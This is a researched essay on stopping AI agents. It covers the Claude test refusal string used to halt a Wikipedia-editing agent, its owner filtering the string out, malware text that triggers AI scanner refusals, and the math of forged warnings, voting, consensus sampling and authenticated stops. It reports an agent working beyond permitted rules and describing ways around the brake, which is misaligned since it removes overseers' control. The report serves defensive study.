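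A fetched page caused the best-documented halt. In early March 2026, an agent built on Claude was editing Wikipedia under the name TomWikiAssist. It wrote articles on subjects such as AI safety without the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots. Volunteers flagged its work on 6 March, and the agent confirmed that it was an AI. An editor then posted the string, with a remark about testing the "claude killswitch", on the agent's talk page, where editors leave messages for an account. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent stopped responding, and another editor formally blocked the account.

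*The Refusal String Attack*, a post by clawtom on the agent's blog, describes the same events from the agent's side. The agent's scheduled runs stopped each time they fetched the talk page. They left no error message, so the failure could have been a timeout or a bug. The first clue was a series of usage policy violations in the logs, which suggested that the agent itself had done something wrong. Removing Wikipedia from its goals didn't fix the problem, probably because the saved context still held the string from earlier runs. Finding the string took twelve hours of debugging. The owner then made the software replace it before Claude could read it, and cleared the saved context.

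Less than a week after the block, the editor who had imposed it asked the agent about its purpose. Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages, and the agent answered at length. When another editor posted the string again, it had no effect. The agent complained, accusing the editor of harassment and "targeted interference", and then lost access to its talk page too. In a later post, *The Interrogation*, clawtom (2026) called the string a prompt injection technique, meaning text planted to manipulate a model.

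Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the switch didn't work, but according to The Wikipedian, it failed only on the second attempt. The Wikipedian has the better evidence, because an editor searched the software's public record and found that the owner had changed the code between the two attempts. The claim of twelve hours of debugging is less certain, because it comes from a blog written by a language model, whose owner said he "might have suggested" that it write about its experience on Wikipedia.

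### A protest or sabotage

The editor who first posted the string had a reasonable objection. The agent was breaking Wikipedia's rules, and even its own blog described the block as fair. But only administrators can block an account, and a block stops an agent's edits while leaving the agent running. An ordinary editor had no official way to stop the agent and didn't know who owned it. In the terms used for the warehouse, the editor was a bystander with a true warning, and the string was an available brake that took little effort to use.

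If the agent's report is accurate, the string also stopped work unrelated to the few disputed articles, because the agent's runs kept failing after its owner took Wikipedia off its list. The second attempt is harder to defend than the first. By then the agent's account could no longer edit articles, and the string would have stopped the agent while it was answering an editor's question.

When the runs began to fail, the owner could not tell protest from sabotage, because a volunteer enforcing the rules, a bored vandal and a business rival would all have caused the same refusal. The editor's remark about a kill switch revealed the motive, but only to someone who had already worked out which page to look at. According to Gizmodo, the owner objected to the switch and called the ban an overreaction.

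His filter protected the agent from vandals, but it also took the brake away from editors with good reasons to use it. Other agents could get the same protection, since clawtom (2026), in *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook*, proposed adding a similar filter to NanoClaw, the open-source software the agent ran on. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent also used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to describe ways around the brake. A brake that bystanders can use works only until the owner learns about it, and the owners most determined to keep an agent running have the most reason to remove it.

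### Stopping the inspector

Other agents look for wrongdoing, and halting one can help an attacker far more than halting an agent that writes encyclopedia articles. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* considers a system in which a model reads a document and decides which checks to run on it. If the document contains the string, the model stops before choosing any checks, and the record can look as if the assessment was completed normally.

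Frichette adds that a customer of an online service could put the string into their own sessions to escape an automated compliance check. The string could also reveal that a service ran on Claude, which would help someone plan a more specific attack. Frichette's page lists a piece of malware as a real-world example of the technique.

A program that scans software for malware might let a file through by default unless the model objects. This is dangerous because the file also gets through if the model never answers. Olejnik recommends marking such a file "assessment incomplete" and checking it another way, so that the default is to hold the file.

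### Withdrawal and what replaced it

The string had stopped working by May 2026. In a Hacker News discussion around the start of that month, a user reported that Claude Opus 4.7 kept responding when given the string and repeated it back. Frichette then marked the technique as deprecated and wrote that Anthropic had patched it. A later version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation omits the string without giving a reason. It still warns about resetting the context, because genuine refusals persist in the same way.

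The same discussion was mainly about another apparent trigger. Some users found that Claude Code stopped, or charged them extra, when a project's saved history contained a certain reference to OpenClaw, but others couldn't reproduce this. Commenters suspected a clumsy check meant to bill OpenClaw users separately, and pointed out that people could plant the reference in their projects to sabotage anyone who opened them with Claude.

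Malware authors could also set off the safety filters with ordinary language instead of a published string. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, David Cohen (2026) of the software security firm JFrog tested several models on a malware sample that opened with text resembling a forbidden request about weapons. Every Claude setup refused to complete the analysis. Gemini caught the malware in its chatbot, but a filter blocked its answer when the researchers used the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified the malicious code.

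In the blocked cases, the model was already pointing out the suspicious code when the filter cut off its answer and replaced it with a refusal. Because the attacker hadn't persuaded the model of anything, a more capable model would have done no better behind the same filter.

The security firm ESET found the same trick in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. ESET advises further checks when an answer is missing. The trick doesn't stop conventional scanners that look for known patterns or watch what a program does, according to an analysis quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026).

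Anthropic has since made refusals easier to diagnose. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal comes with a category, such as cybersecurity, and a short explanation. Developers can also have another Claude model retry the request. But the software still receives a refusal as a successful response, so an operator who watches only the error rate won't notice that an agent has stopped.

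### How the string differed from induced doubt

A classifier matched the string and ended the session, regardless of what the agent was doing or how sure it was of its plan. The string didn't make Claude doubt anything, so the case isn't evidence that a reasoned warning would stop a Claude agent.

| | Test string | False warning to an agent that can doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the halt | A match with a fixed pattern | Grounds for thinking that an action could be worse than the default |
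| What it stops | The whole session | The actions the warning bears on |
| What rewording does | Breaks the match | Can make the warning weaker or stronger |
| What ends the halt | Removing the string from the context | Evidence against the warning, or losing the warning from memory |
| What a filter costs | Almost nothing | True warnings that look the same |

The last row matters most for defence. A few lines of code can remove a known string, and the agent loses no useful information. No such filter exists for a report of an overheating motor, because people can word it in countless ways and it may be true. The spoken warnings halted simulated robots less reliably than the string halted Claude agents, but they would be much harder to filter out.

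Anyone who could write where the agent read could use the string, and nothing in the text proved who had written it. Inducing doubt, for example with a false warning on a talk page, has the same two weaknesses. But an agent stopped this way might be able to report which sentence made it stop, which could save its owner some of those twelve hours.

A halt caused by doubt can also persist, but not always. Under the unanimity rule, the agent stays halted until something rules out the dissenting model, much as the test string kept agents halted until someone cleaned the history. An agent built on a language model may reason its way out of a doubt, but if it saves the warning, it will reread the warning on every run. Clearing the history before a restart would remove the warning, but if the warning was true, the agent would restart unaware of a real danger.

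## Setting how much doubt should halt the agent

An attacker can easily block an agent that halts at every warning, but an agent that ignores warnings will eventually miss a real danger. How much doubt should halt the agent depends on how much harm a needless halt or a missed danger would do, and on how often warnings are true. A designer can estimate these, but an attacker can change how often warnings are true.

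### Pricing the two errors

Let F be the cost of a false halt. Let M be the cost of a missed halt, meaning how much worse it is to carry on than to halt when there is danger. If the probability of danger is p, halting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because a halt is wasted only when there is no danger. Carrying on has an expected cost of pM. Halting is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

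p > F/(F + M).

Suppose a false halt in the warehouse costs $100 in lost sorting and a missed halt costs $5,000 for a burnt-out motor. The threshold is then 100/5,100, or 1.96%, so the arm should halt even if the probability that something is wrong is only 2%. The cost of a false halt depends largely on the default action. If a gentler default cut that cost to $10, the threshold would fall to 0.2%.

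Hill objected that the unanimity rule ignores the stakes, and this threshold takes them into account. A designer who wants to keep the rule can use the threshold to decide which models count as plausible. The arm would then consult a model in which the motor is overheating only if that model had more than a 1.96% chance of being right. But the threshold has to apply to the combined probability of all the dangerous models. If five different faults each have a 1% chance, none passes the threshold alone, even though the chance that something is wrong is about 5%.

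### How forged warnings make a brake worthless

Suppose 1 task in 10,000 is dangerous, and warnings occur in 90% of dangerous tasks and 0.1% of safe ones. A million tasks would then include 100 dangerous ones and produce 90 true warnings and about 1,000 false ones. A warning would therefore mean an 8.3% chance of danger. This is well above the threshold, so halting is worthwhile even though about eleven in twelve warnings are false.

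Now suppose attackers forge warnings in 1% of tasks, and the agent can't tell these from the others. This adds about 10,000 false warnings, which lowers the chance that a warning signals danger to about 0.8%. That is below the threshold, so the owner does better to ignore all warnings.

| Cost per million tasks | Ignore all warnings | Halt at every warning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | $500,000 | $150,000 |
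| Forged warnings in 1% of tasks | $500,000 | $1,150,000 |

The brake saves $350,000 per million tasks when there is no attack. Under attack, it costs more than having no brake, so a sensible owner switches it off and loses that saving.

The attacker could achieve this with fewer forgeries. Halting at every warning is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than M/F = 50 false warnings for each true one, or 4,500 for the 90 true ones. Honest mistakes already account for 1,000 false warnings, so about 3,500 forgeries, or one in every 290 tasks, are enough to make the brake worthless.

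Raising the cost of a missed halt, M, can keep the brake worth using, but it doesn't defeat the attack. If M were $50,000, the owner would still halt at every warning, and the forgeries would cost about $1 million per million tasks. The attacker either gets the brake switched off or causes false halts. Making false halts cheaper helps more. With forgeries in 1% of tasks and M back at $5,000, halting at every warning becomes worthwhile again once a false halt costs less than about $41.

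### Why asking for more caution can backfire

Developers of language-model agents rarely set a numerical threshold. They are more likely to tell the agent to be careful, which lowers the threshold by an unknown amount. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, measured the effect of such instructions when someone forges warnings. Xiao took 51 of Liu and colleagues' AgentAbstain task pairs and planted a false "urgent compliance hold", labeled as unverified, in text the agent would read. The official records still showed no problem, so the right response was to do the task.

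The table shows how often an agent completed the ordinary task but failed the same task with the false notice added.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini completed 96% of the tasks without a false notice under both sets of instructions. A developer who tested it without an attacker would have concluded that the extra caution had no downside. The result for GPT-5.4 is less clear because the cautious instructions also made it fail more ordinary tasks.

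The wording of a warning can matter as much as the risk it describes. In seven document tasks, Xiao described the same legal hold either as a prohibition in capital letters or as plain facts about a court case. DeepSeek stopped in all seven tasks after the prohibition and in none after the plain facts. The other two models also stopped more often after the prohibition, but the samples were tiny and the pattern didn't hold consistently in a second set of tasks. Still, an agent that responds to alarming wording could be easier to stop for an attacker who chooses that wording than for an honest colleague who states the facts plainly.

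Besides halting or carrying on, an agent can check the warning. Xiao told the agents to compare any warning from an untrusted source with the official records or the document itself before stopping. On 15 document tasks with false notices, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% under the cautious instructions to 100%, DeepSeek's from 27% to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. On a second set of tasks, which involved publishing documents, GPT-5.4's rate rose only from 31% to 38%.

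Such a check depends on evidence that the attacker can't alter. When Xiao changed the approval records as well, the agents stopped in at least 93% of the document tasks, which was the right response to those records. Xiao also supplied the labels marking sources as trusted or untrusted, so the experiment doesn't show how a real system would assign them.

In the warehouse, a check could restore most of the brake's value. Suppose it costs $5 and gives the right answer 95% of the time. If the arm checks every warning and halts only when the check confirms the danger, the total cost under attack is about $182,000 per million tasks, compared with $150,000 for halting at every warning before the attack.

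### Requiring several objections

A designer can also require more than one objection before the agent halts. Suppose objections can come from n separate channels, such as a heat sensor, a current meter or a person at a console. An attacker controls f of them, and the agent halts when at least k object.

Assume for now that honest channels never make mistakes. To keep the attacker from forcing a halt, k has to be larger than f. To keep the attacker from suppressing a halt, the n − f honest channels must be able to reach k on their own. Both conditions hold only if

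f + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − f,

which requires n to be at least 2f + 1. Withstanding one hostile channel therefore takes at least three channels, and withstanding two takes at least five.

Under the unanimity rule, a single objection halts the agent, so k is 1. The rule fails the condition if any channel is hostile, but hostile channels can't prevent a halt if at least one honest channel objects.

Real channels make mistakes. Suppose each of three honest channels objects in 1% of safe tasks and fails to object in 10% of dangerous ones, and that these errors are independent. With k = 2, a false halt requires two or three mistaken objections, so its probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The last two columns show the worst an attacker could do by controlling one of the three channels.

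| Objections needed (k) | False halts, all honest | Missed halts, all honest | False halts if a hostile channel always objects | Missed halts if a hostile channel never objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97% | 0.1% | 100% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 27.1% | 0.01% | 100% |

The best rule depends on the costs. The next table uses the warehouse costs and a danger rate of 1 task in 10,000, and it adds a system that halts the agent when at least three of its five channels object. Having no brake costs $500,000 per million tasks.

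| Rule | All channels honest | One always objects | One never objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | $2,970,000 | $100,000,000 | $1,990,000 |
| 2 of 3 | $44,000 | $1,990,000 | $105,000 |
| 3 of 3 | $136,000 | $105,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 of 5 | $5,000 | $61,000 | $27,000 |

Halting at one objection causes about six times as much loss as having no brake, even without an attacker. This is because danger is so rare that a 3% rate of false halts causes more loss than the brake prevents. Requiring two objections out of three greatly reduces the loss when all the channels are honest. But if a hostile channel always objects, one mistaken objection from an honest channel is enough to halt the arm, and the loss rises to four times that of having no brake.

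So three channels satisfy the inequality for one attacker, but it assumes that honest channels never err. Adding two more channels lowers the worst case to $61,000, not counting the cost of the channels. An owner would soon notice a channel that always objects, so a careful attacker would object less often and do less damage.

### Two-out-of-three voting in industry

Chemical plants and oil platforms have automatic safety systems that shut equipment down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Engineers call a needless shutdown a spurious trip. Two-out-of-three voting is a common design for these systems in the process industry, according to *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020). Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that a system that trips when k of n channels signal a trip can tolerate n − k channels that fail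 to respond and k − 1 that respond falsely. A two-out-of-three system can tolerate one of each.

Spurious trips affect safety as well as production. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that restarting a plant carries risks, and that a trip can itself be dangerous, as when an airbag goes off while someone is driving. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, warns that frequent false trips destroy operators' trust in the safety function, and that operators may then bypass it, sometimes permanently. An agent's owner might likewise switch off a brake that attackers have made useless. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function. An agent's designer could set a similar limit on false halts.

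Ye gives formulas for the rate of spurious trips. Let λ be the number of false signals per year from one sensor, T the time it takes to repair a sensor, and β the share of false signals that come from a cause common to all the sensors. The rates are

one of three: 3λ

two of three: 6((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ.

In the two-of-three formula, the first term covers separate faults, where one of the three sensors gives a false signal and one of the other two does the same before anyone repairs the first. The second term covers shared causes, which trip the system at once.

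Suppose each sensor gives a false signal once in ten years and repairs take three days. A one-of-three system then trips falsely about every 3.3 years. A two-of-three system would trip falsely about every 2,000 years if all the faults were independent. If 5% of the faults have a shared cause, it does so about every 180 years, and at 15%, about every 65 years. At that point almost all the false trips come from shared causes, so faster repairs would barely help.

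### When channels fail together

Shares of that size are realistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It recommended assuming that 11% to 20% of failures have shared causes, depending on the equipment, up from 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook. These figures cover failures to respond, however, and Lundteigen and Rausand caution that the share may differ for false signals. For instance, sticking can prevent a valve from closing but can't make it close by mistake.

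Aircraft have suffered both kinds of error from shared faults. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measured the angle of the airflow on an Airbus A321 stuck at similar wrong values. The flight computer treated two similar readings as correct, so it rejected the third sensor, the only one working. The stall protection system then pushed the nose down, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. The aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute when the commander took over and levelled it off, according to an interim report by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator.

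On an Airbus A320 near Perpignan in 2008, stuck sensors instead kept the protection from triggering. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that water had entered two of them during rinsing three days earlier and then froze in flight. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew didn't know about the fault and stalled the aircraft during a low-altitude demonstration, and it crashed.

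Language models share errors to a much greater extent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate and compared the verdicts with those of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among n voters into an equivalent number of independent voters:

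n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For Kohli's panel, this gives 2.2. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, though independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Better models don't solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models can add independent evidence without improving accuracy. A panel of eleven strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority verdict was right slightly less often than that of the three strong models.

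In the warehouse, shared errors can undo the benefit of voting. Suppose half of each channel's false objections and half of its missed dangers come from causes that affect all three channels at once. Under the two-of-three rule, false halts then rise from 0.03% to 0.5% and missed halts from 2.8% to 5.8%. The cost rises from $44,000 to about $536,000 per million tasks, which is more than the cost of having no brake.

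An attacker can also act as a shared cause. If one hidden speaker reaches three language models through a shared transcript, f rises from zero to three. A designer should therefore count the inputs that an attacker would have to reach separately. Otherwise the design will repeat the mistake the household robots apparently made when they treated two warnings from one speaker as independent.

Letting the channels discuss a plan before they vote can also spread an attack. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) tested panels of language models that included persistent attackers. In 11 of 12 comparisons, combining the models' opinions from before the debate was more accurate than using the whole debate, by as much as 20 percentage points. A system that needs several objections should collect them before the channels can read one another's.

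### Consensus sampling

A vote works when each channel gives a yes or a no. Language models instead assign a probability to every possible answer, and the algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* uses these probabilities directly. Adam Tauman Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai and Or Zamir designed it for a group of models of which some may be unsafe, without anyone knowing which. The user chooses s, the number of models that the guarantee relies on, out of n in total. The user also chooses R, the maximum number of rounds. In each round the system does the following:

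1. It picks one of the n models at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It finds the probability that each of the n models gives to that answer.
3. It releases the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all n.

If no answer passes within R rounds, the system abstains.

Suppose s is 2 and three models give an answer probabilities of 30%, 20% and 1%. The two lowest average 10.5% and all three average 17%, so the system releases the answer with a probability of 10.5/17, or about 62%. If only one model would ever give the answer, the two lowest probabilities are zero and the system never releases it, so a single hostile model can't get its own answer released without at least one other model that might give it.

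The limit on risk follows from the third step. The chance of drawing a particular answer in a round is the average of all n probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of release cancels that average and leaves the average of the s lowest. For any answer, the s lowest figures can't average more than the figures from the s safest models. Adding up over all unsafe answers and all R rounds gives

probability of an unsafe answer ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

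If the two safest models give an unsafe answer once in a million times on average, ten rounds raise the rate to at most once in 100,000. This limit holds for any definition of "unsafe", even one nobody has written down, and doesn't require the models to agree.

The risk stays low partly because the system can abstain, but Kalai, Kalai and Zamir note that an adversary can force it to abstain when s is 1. A hostile model only has to assign zero probability to every answer the others might give. The unanimity rule has the same weakness, except that there a hostile model blocks an action instead of an answer.

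Limiting abstention requires that the safe models form a majority and overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. If one model outputs "halt" 90% of the time and "continue" 10%, and another outputs "halt" 30% and "continue" 70%, their overlap is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. For three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the theorem guarantees that each round has at least a 10% chance of releasing an answer. The chance of abstaining after R rounds is then at most 0.9^R, or 35% after ten rounds and just under 1% after 44.

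The need for a majority matches the earlier condition on k. Ruling out an answer completely takes s models that assign it zero probability, so s plays the role of k. The other n − s models may be hostile, so f is n − s. The condition f + 1 ≤ k then becomes n − s + 1 ≤ s, which is true only when s is more than half of n.

Overlap is the harder requirement to meet. Two good models can word the same advice in many ways, so the overlap between long texts may be close to zero, and the system would then nearly always abstain. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir expect more overlap where answers are short and tightly specified. The method would suit an agent that chooses among 25 actions, as the household robots did, better than one that writes a report.

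An attacker using a hidden trigger has to plant the same one in more than n − s of the models. But some prompts that defeat one model's safety training also defeat many others, so a safe majority may not exist when an attacker uses one.

### A test with hidden messages

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir tested the algorithm on images that secretly carried a message. Two of the sources were the ordinary image generator Janus-Pro-7B. The third was a version that hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its pictures, where a viewer can't see it. They ran 30 prompts with s set to 2.

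| Method | Abstained | Released an image with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a source at random | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, 1 round | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 2 rounds | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 3 rounds | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 4 rounds | 0% | 0% |

The researchers call this a sanity check. It was an easy test because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the hostile source assigned all its probability to its own image, which made that image stand out. With only 30 prompts, the zeros in the last column are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

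If s had been 1, the same hostile source would have made the system abstain almost every time, because the source gave zero probability to every image except its own.

### Safety and liveness

Researchers who study networks of unreliable computers distinguish safety, which means that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually does. A system that never acts is perfectly safe but has no liveness. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) gives an example from agents that carry out transactions on public ledgers. When such a system can't find a route for a transaction, nothing executes, so its safety condition holds trivially even though the customer gets nothing.

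False halts are failures of liveness, which attackers seem to find easier to cause than wrong decisions. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of language-model agents could agree on a number, including when one to four hostile agents joined eight honest ones. The hostile agents rarely steered the group to an invalid number, but they often kept it from agreeing at all.

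Merely mentioning the threat also made valid agreement less frequent. With no hostile agents present, the larger of the two models tested reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs, but in only 59.1% when the instructions added that hostile agents might exist. Both models were small and are now old, but the drop resembles what Xiao found when asking newer agents to be more cautious.

No rule for abstaining removes the problem entirely. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies a learner that must classify a stream of inputs, some inserted by an attacker, and may abstain when unsure. The paper constructs cases in which the total number of mistakes and abstentions must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds means a total at least about ten times as large.

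### A sampler that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which removes the option to abstain so that the system always returns an answer (liveness). It runs the same R rounds but keeps a record of the rejected answers. If every round fails, it shortlists up to s answers that came closest to release. For each one, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities that the models gave it, then returns the answer with the largest total.

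That last step is meant to stop hostile models from blocking safe answers by giving them very low probabilities. But n − s is also the number of models that may be hostile. If the safe models barely overlap, every answer on the shortlist has little support from them, and the hostile models' probabilities can decide which answer is chosen.

The paper compares the two methods in simulations with models that an attacker controls. It reports how often the final answer came from a safe model and how often the system abstained. Subtracting both rates from 100% gives how often the answer came from an unsafe model.

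| Setting | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
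| | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The paper describes the rise in answers from safe models as a fivefold gain in safety, but this counts every abstention as unsafe. The new method also released answers from unsafe models more often in all three settings, and more than twice as often in two of them. But a larger share of the answers it released came from safe models. When the unsafe models colluded, that share was 68%, compared with only about 9% for ordinary consensus sampling.

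Which method is better for a given use depends on the losses F and M from the start of this section. If an abstention counts as a false halt, with loss F, and an answer from an unsafe model counts as a missed halt, with loss M, then ordinary consensus sampling has the lower loss when M is more than about 8 times F in the first setting, 11 times in the second and 5 times in the third. In the warehouse M is 50 times F, so the ability to abstain is worth keeping. These ratios assume that every answer from an unsafe model does harm. If only some do, M has to be correspondingly larger.

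The new method's guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The paper limits the risk to n times the average risk of the safe models, plus a term it calls negligible. This term is the chance that all R rounds fail multiplied by the chance that the final pick is unsafe. The first chance equals the rate at which ordinary consensus sampling abstains, which was 72% to 83% in the paper's own simulations.

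Kalai, Kalai and Zamir prove that any method that never abstains must lose some safety. In the worst case, its risk is at least 1/Z times the average risk of the s models it relies on, where Z is the chance that one round of consensus sampling releases an answer. If Z is 0.1, the factor is 10, which may be tolerable when the models are very safe. If Z is one in a million, the factor is a million, and if the models have no answers in common, there is no limit. A system that can abstain does so most often when Z is small, which is when a forced answer would be most dangerous.

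*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* argues that abstaining is unacceptable in ordinary work such as mathematics or medical diagnosis, where people need an answer. It also describes a compromise in which the system flips a coin after the last failed round to decide whether to abstain or answer. For an agent, the consequences of abstaining are a better guide to how much doubt should halt it. The warehouse arm loses little by putting down its box and waiting, but an aircraft landing in fog can't wait.

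## Separating the operator's brake from outside signals

Signals from operators, bystanders and attackers all reach the warehouse arm in the same transcript. A designer can separate them by giving operators their own channel and limiting what anyone else can do. A hypothetical delivery robot, for example, drives on pavements at up to 1.5 metres per second. Its operators need to be able to stop it at once, and passers-by need a way to warn it, but nobody should be able to keep it stopped for hours with a loudspeaker.

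### An authenticated stop

An authenticated stop is a stop command that is sent separately from the content the agent reads and whose sender the system can verify. Two railway systems that lacked this verification show why it matters.

Polish trains have a radio-stop system. A driver or dispatcher who sees danger sends a series of three tones on a known frequency, and trains in range brake automatically. The tones are publicly known and don't identify the sender, so an attacker needs only cheap radio equipment to stop trains. On the night of 25–26 August 2023, somebody broadcast the tones near Szczecin, in north-west Poland, and stopped about 20 trains. The same broadcasts carried the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. Nobody was hurt, and service resumed within hours. At the time, Poland planned to move almost all its railway radio by 2025 to a digital system that can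 authenticate its users.

The Polish system was open for a good reason, since a driver who sees a car on the tracks has no time to type a password. There is less justification for a weakness in American freight trains, where a device on the last wagon can apply the brakes when the locomotive sends it a radio command. In July 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that an attacker with a software-controlled radio could forge this command and stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. Each message contains a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message to reveal transmission errors, but anyone who knows the formula can calculate the right checksum for a forged message.

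The researcher Neil Smith reported the flaw in 2012. When CISA published its advisory 13 years later, the railway industry was still working on replacement equipment. A designer who puts robots on the street without authentication may face a similar wait for a fix.

For the delivery robot, a digital signature does what the checksum can't:

1. The operator's console writes a command containing the robot's identity and a counter that goes up with every command.
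2. The console signs the command with a secret key that only the operators hold.
3. A small controller in the robot checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them.
4. The controller rejects the command if it names another robot or if the counter is no higher than the last one accepted. Otherwise it starts the default.

The counter stops an attacker from recording a real command and replaying it. The robot holds only the public key, so someone who steals the robot and takes it apart still can't stop the others.

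The controller should sit between the language model and the motors, and it should not accept ordinary text. The model then can't delay or prevent the stop, and receives notice of it only afterwards. For a software agent, the designer can put a similar controller between the agent and its tools. The controller holds the passwords for email and payments, and after a stop it refuses every request the agent makes.

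Separation alone seemed to help in Steinberg and Gal's tests, but it doesn't verify who sent a command. The American trains used a dedicated radio link, and an attacker could still forge messages on it.

The robot should also have a physical stop button that works without a cryptographic key or a network connection, because keys expire and networks fail. A stranger can press it too, but only by walking up to the robot, and the button stops only that robot. A remote stop also cannot replace the robot's own obstacle detection. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 7.5 metres in the five seconds an operator might take to notice a danger.

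### A limited channel for bystanders

A bystander without a key may still know that the pavement ahead has just collapsed. The designer can let a bystander's warning change what the robot does, while limiting how much and for how long.

Slowing down gives most of the safety of stopping. Suppose the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It needs about 1.2 metres to stop from full speed, but only about 23 centimetres from 0.5 metres per second. A robot that slows to 0.5 metres per second after every warning can keep working and still stop almost at once if the danger turns out to be real.

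Here is one set of limits for the delivery robot:

- After a warning, it slows down and checks with whatever sensors bear on the claim. It may pause for up to 20 seconds.
- If the sensors confirm the danger, the limits no longer apply, and the robot stays away for as long as the danger lasts.
- If the sensors can't settle the matter, it sends the warning and a picture to a person, and takes another route if a short one exists.
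- Unconfirmed warnings may cost it at most three minutes in any hour, counting pauses, slow driving and detours together.

Someone who shouts at the robot all day can therefore take up at most 5% of its working time. The limit has to cover all unconfirmed warnings together. If it applied to each wording separately, an attacker could get another 5% by rewording the warning, and differently worded warnings worked best on the household robots.

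Under the unanimity rule, these limits amount to an expiry time on a bystander's model. Until it expires, the model can veto driving at full speed. After that, the agent stops consulting it unless a sensor or a person has backed it up. This weakens the rule's protection. The robot may drive on after a passer-by truthfully reports a gas leak if its sensors can't detect gas and nobody at the company answers.

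An attacker could also use up the three minutes so that the robot no longer slows down for a true warning. The checks and the reports to a person should therefore continue after the allowance has run out. Using up the allowance should itself raise an alert, since honest passers-by will seldom give nine or more unconfirmed warnings in an hour. An operator can then look through the camera and use the authenticated stop if something is wrong. The software should group alerts from the same place into one to keep an attacker from overloading the operators.

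Some bystanders, like the Wikipedia editors who posted the Claude test string, need an official way to get an agent stopped. A phone number and an identity code printed on the robot would let a shopkeeper reach someone who holds the key. Fire crews and police could have their own signed stop command, limited to robots near the incident.

### When contact is lost

If a robot halts whenever it loses contact with its operator, an attacker with a radio jammer can halt it without forging a stop command. If it keeps running when it loses contact, the attacker can use the jammer to block the operator's stop command.

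The usual way to detect lost contact is a heartbeat, a short signed message that the operators' system sends at regular intervals. The designer chooses how many missed heartbeats count as silence. Suppose the system sends one a second and 1% get lost at random. A robot that reacts to two misses in a row will react needlessly about three times in an eight-hour shift. If it waits for three misses in a row, that falls to about once in 35 shifts. Real losses come in clusters, for instance under a bridge, so needless reactions would be more frequent than this.

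Waiting longer makes false halts rarer but gives a jammer more time in which the brake doesn't work. How long the designer can afford depends on what the machine could do in that time. Three seconds means 4.5 metres for the delivery robot and nearly 100 metres for a car on a motorway. The response can also come in stages:

| Time without contact | What the delivery robot does |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Slows to 0.5 metres per second |
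| 15 seconds | Finishes crossing any road it is on, then heads back to where it last had contact |
| 2 minutes | Parks at the edge of the pavement and waits |

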